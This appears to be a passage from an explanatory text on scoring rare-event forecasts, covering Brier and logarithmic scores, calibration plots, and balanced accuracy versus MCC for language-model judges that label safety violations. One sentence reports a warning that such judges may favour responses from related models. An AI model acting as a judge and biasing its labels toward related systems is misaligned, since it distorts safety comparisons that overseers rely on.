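When a forecaster publishes a probability for many users, the evaluator should score that probability. The two usual scores are the Brier score and the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower is better for both, and forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

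The two scores differ most for confident mistakes:

| Forecast for a month that turned out to be in recession | Squared error | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.810 | 2.3 |
| 1% | 0.980 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.9 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

The Brier score barely distinguishes a forecast of 1% from one of 0.1%. The logarithmic score does, which is useful for insuring against a rare disaster, but it becomes infinite if a recession occurs in even one month with a forecast of 0%. A model that rounds to whole percentages can easily produce such a forecast, so the evaluator should set a minimum probability in advance.

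The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score can also reverse a ranking. In the simulation by Baygin and colleagues with three versions of the same probabilities, the calibrated version ranks first on both scores. The overconfident version does slightly better than the underconfident one on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic score (0.547 against 0.519).

Brier and logarithmic scores are hard to interpret without the score for always forecasting the base rate, π. In 1990–2024, 8.6% of months were in recession, so this constant forecast has a Brier score of π(1−π) = 0.078 and a logarithmic score of 0.293. The Brier skill score is the proportional improvement on the constant forecast's Brier score. For Billakanti and Shin's at-risk model, it is 0.37 three months ahead and −0.11 twelve months ahead, so the twelve-month probabilities were worse than always forecasting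 8.6%. The comparison slightly favours the constant forecast, because nobody knew in 1990 what the base rate would be. But always forecasting 16%, the share of recession months in 1960–1989, would have given a Brier score of about 0.084, which is still better than the model's 0.087 at twelve months.

### Do quiet months dominate the Brier score?

The rarer outcome contributes most of the Brier score's penalty, although Lahiri and Yang object that the more common outcome tends to overwhelm the score. Someone who always forecasts 8.6% has a squared error of 0.836 in each recession month and 0.007 in every other month, so the 36 recession months account for 91% of the total. In general, if the forecast is always the base rate π, the events' share of the penalty is 1 − π, which grows as events become rarer.

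The objection is partly right about comparisons between forecasters. Suppose a model raises its forecast from 30% to 40% in all 36 recession months, but also from 2% to 10% in the other 384 months. The higher forecasts reduce the total squared error by 4.7 in the recession months and increase it by 3.7 in the others, so most of the gain disappears. Whether it should disappear depends on whether anyone acts differently at 10% than at 2%.

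The Brier score implicitly assumes that many users consider a false alarm worse than a miss. When a false alarm costs c and a miss costs 1 − c, the score equals twice the average cost of the decisions users would make from the published probabilities, with c equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A false alarm is worse than a miss for half of those values. The logarithmic score gives much more weight to values of c near 0 and 1, so it takes more account of users for whom a miss is extremely bad. If users' costs fall in a narrower range, a decision curve over that range is more relevant than either score.

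Evaluators can also report the average squared error separately for recession months and other months, as Billakanti and Shin did. Evaluators shouldn't rank forecasters on the recession months alone, because a forecaster who always said 100% would get a perfect score.

### Checking calibration

A calibration plot shows whether the forecast probabilities match how often the event happened. The evaluator sorts the forecasts into groups, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and plots the event rate in each group against the group's average forecast. If the forecasts are well calibrated, the points are close to the diagonal. With 36 recession months from four recessions, the high-probability groups may contain recession months from only one or two recessions, so a few wide groups are better than ten narrow ones. The plot should also show how many cases each group contains.

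Summaries of the plot depend on how the forecasts are grouped. Baygin and colleagues constructed 5,000 calibrated forecasts and found that the average distance from the diagonal rose from 0.013 with ten groups to 0.019 with twenty. The calibration slope requires no grouping. It is the coefficient on the forecast's log-odds in a logistic regression of the outcome, and a value below 1 indicates overconfidence. The slopes were 1.04 for the calibrated forecasts, 0.52 for the overconfident version and 2.08 for the underconfident one.

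Calibration and skill are separate, so an evaluator needs to check both. Lahiri and Wang (2012) found significant skill only in the survey's forecasts of falling GDP for the current quarter and the next two, but these were poorly calibrated. The four-quarter forecasts passed the calibration tests but had no significant skill.

### When the calls are used to estimate a rate

Much of the case against using balanced accuracy for rare events is that it tolerates many false alarms, which assumes that someone acts on each warning. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for a setting where nobody needs to act on any single label. Developers of language models often use another model as a "judge" to label each response, for example as breaking a safety rule or not, and then compare the share of violations between models.

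If the true share of violations is x, the judge will report

$$y = \text{recall} \times x + \text{FPR} \times (1-x)$$

where FPR is the judge's false positive rate. If two models' true shares differ by Δx, the reported shares differ by J × Δx. A judge with a J of 0.5 therefore halves every difference. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J.

In one of their examples, two judges labelled 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% were violations:

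| | TP | FP | FN | TN | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 63 | 133 | 20 | 784 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.427 |
| Judge B | 47 | 69 | 36 | 848 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.423 |

Collot and colleagues consider A the right choice, although F1 and accuracy favour B. A team that reviews every flagged response might prefer B, because A avoids 16 misses but adds 64 false alarms compared with B. B is better for anyone who considers a miss less than four times as bad as a false alarm.

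They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges, each of which ranked five models. Choosing the judge with the highest balanced accuracy gave the best ranking 75% of the time, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They didn't test MCC, which may be a better choice still. The judge with the larger J also tends to give noisier estimates, because the sampling error of a reported share depends on how often the judge answers "yes". For two models with similar shares of violations, the expected difference in reported shares divided by its sampling error is proportional to J/√(q(1−q)), where q is the share of "yes" labels. At a given base rate, MCC is also proportional to this quantity.

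By this measure, A and B are almost equally good. In their other example, with a base rate of 20%, judge A has a J of 0.225 and judge B has 0.200, so A has the higher balanced accuracy. But MCC is 0.35 for A and 0.41 for B, which means B could detect the same difference with about a quarter fewer responses. Balanced accuracy is still convenient when the labelled sample has a different base rate from the responses the judge will later label, because MCC would first have to be recomputed at the new rate.

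Both scores rely on the judge making errors at the same rates for every model. Collot and colleagues warn that judges may favour responses from related models, in which case no score from the pooled sample will reveal the distortion.

### What to report

A report should let readers with different costs recompute the result. This template uses the yield spread as an example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
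| Event and period | A recession starts within 12 months; January 1962 to November 2021 |
| Cases, events and base rate | 15,818 days; 2,104 positive days from eight recessions; 13.3% |
| Threshold and how the evaluator set it | 0.91 percentage points or less; highest balanced accuracy on the same data |
| Confusion matrix | TP 1,939, FP 3,425, FN 165, TN 10,289 |
| Lead score and no-skill values | Cost of 4,415 at k = 6; 12,624 for never warning, 13,714 for always warning |
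| Companion scores | Recall 92%, precision 36% |
| Both curves, with areas and no-skill values | AUROC 0.913 (0.5); AUPRC 0.585 (about 0.133) |
| Uncertainty | Standard error of AUROC about 0.07, counting each recession as one event |

When the forecasts are probabilities, the template also needs a Brier or logarithmic score, the same score for always forecasting the base rate, and a calibration plot. Baygin and colleagues recommend naming the software, its version and its settings as well.

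Publishing the counts also makes errors easier to find. Accuracy is an average of recall and the share of non-events called "no", weighted by the base rate, so it must lie between them. If a report gives an accuracy of 0.95, a recall of 0.90 and a share of non-events called "no" of 0.92, the figures can't all come from the same set of calls. Rounding hides smaller errors. In an example from Baygin and colleagues with 100 events and 900 non-events, nine confusion matrices matched the values of these three measures to two decimals, but only one matched them to four.

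Some signs suggest that the evaluator has chosen the wrong lead score:

- Always saying "no" or always saying "yes" scores as well as the forecaster.
- The score is nearly the same for two sets of calls that users would consider very different.
- Users prefer a threshold that lowers the score.
- Discarding some of the non-events changes which forecaster comes first, although nothing about the intended use has changed.
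- The score is high, but the calls miss most of the events.

The last of these appears in *Revisiting performance metrics for prediction with rare outcomes* (Adhikari, Normand and colleagues, 2021), which predicted deaths after heart valve surgery. Every method had high accuracy and a false positive rate below 1%, but recall was below 7% and calibration was poor. In the paper's simulations, recall could be low even when AUROC was above 0.9. As with the dialysis predictions described earlier, a lower threshold might have caught more deaths.
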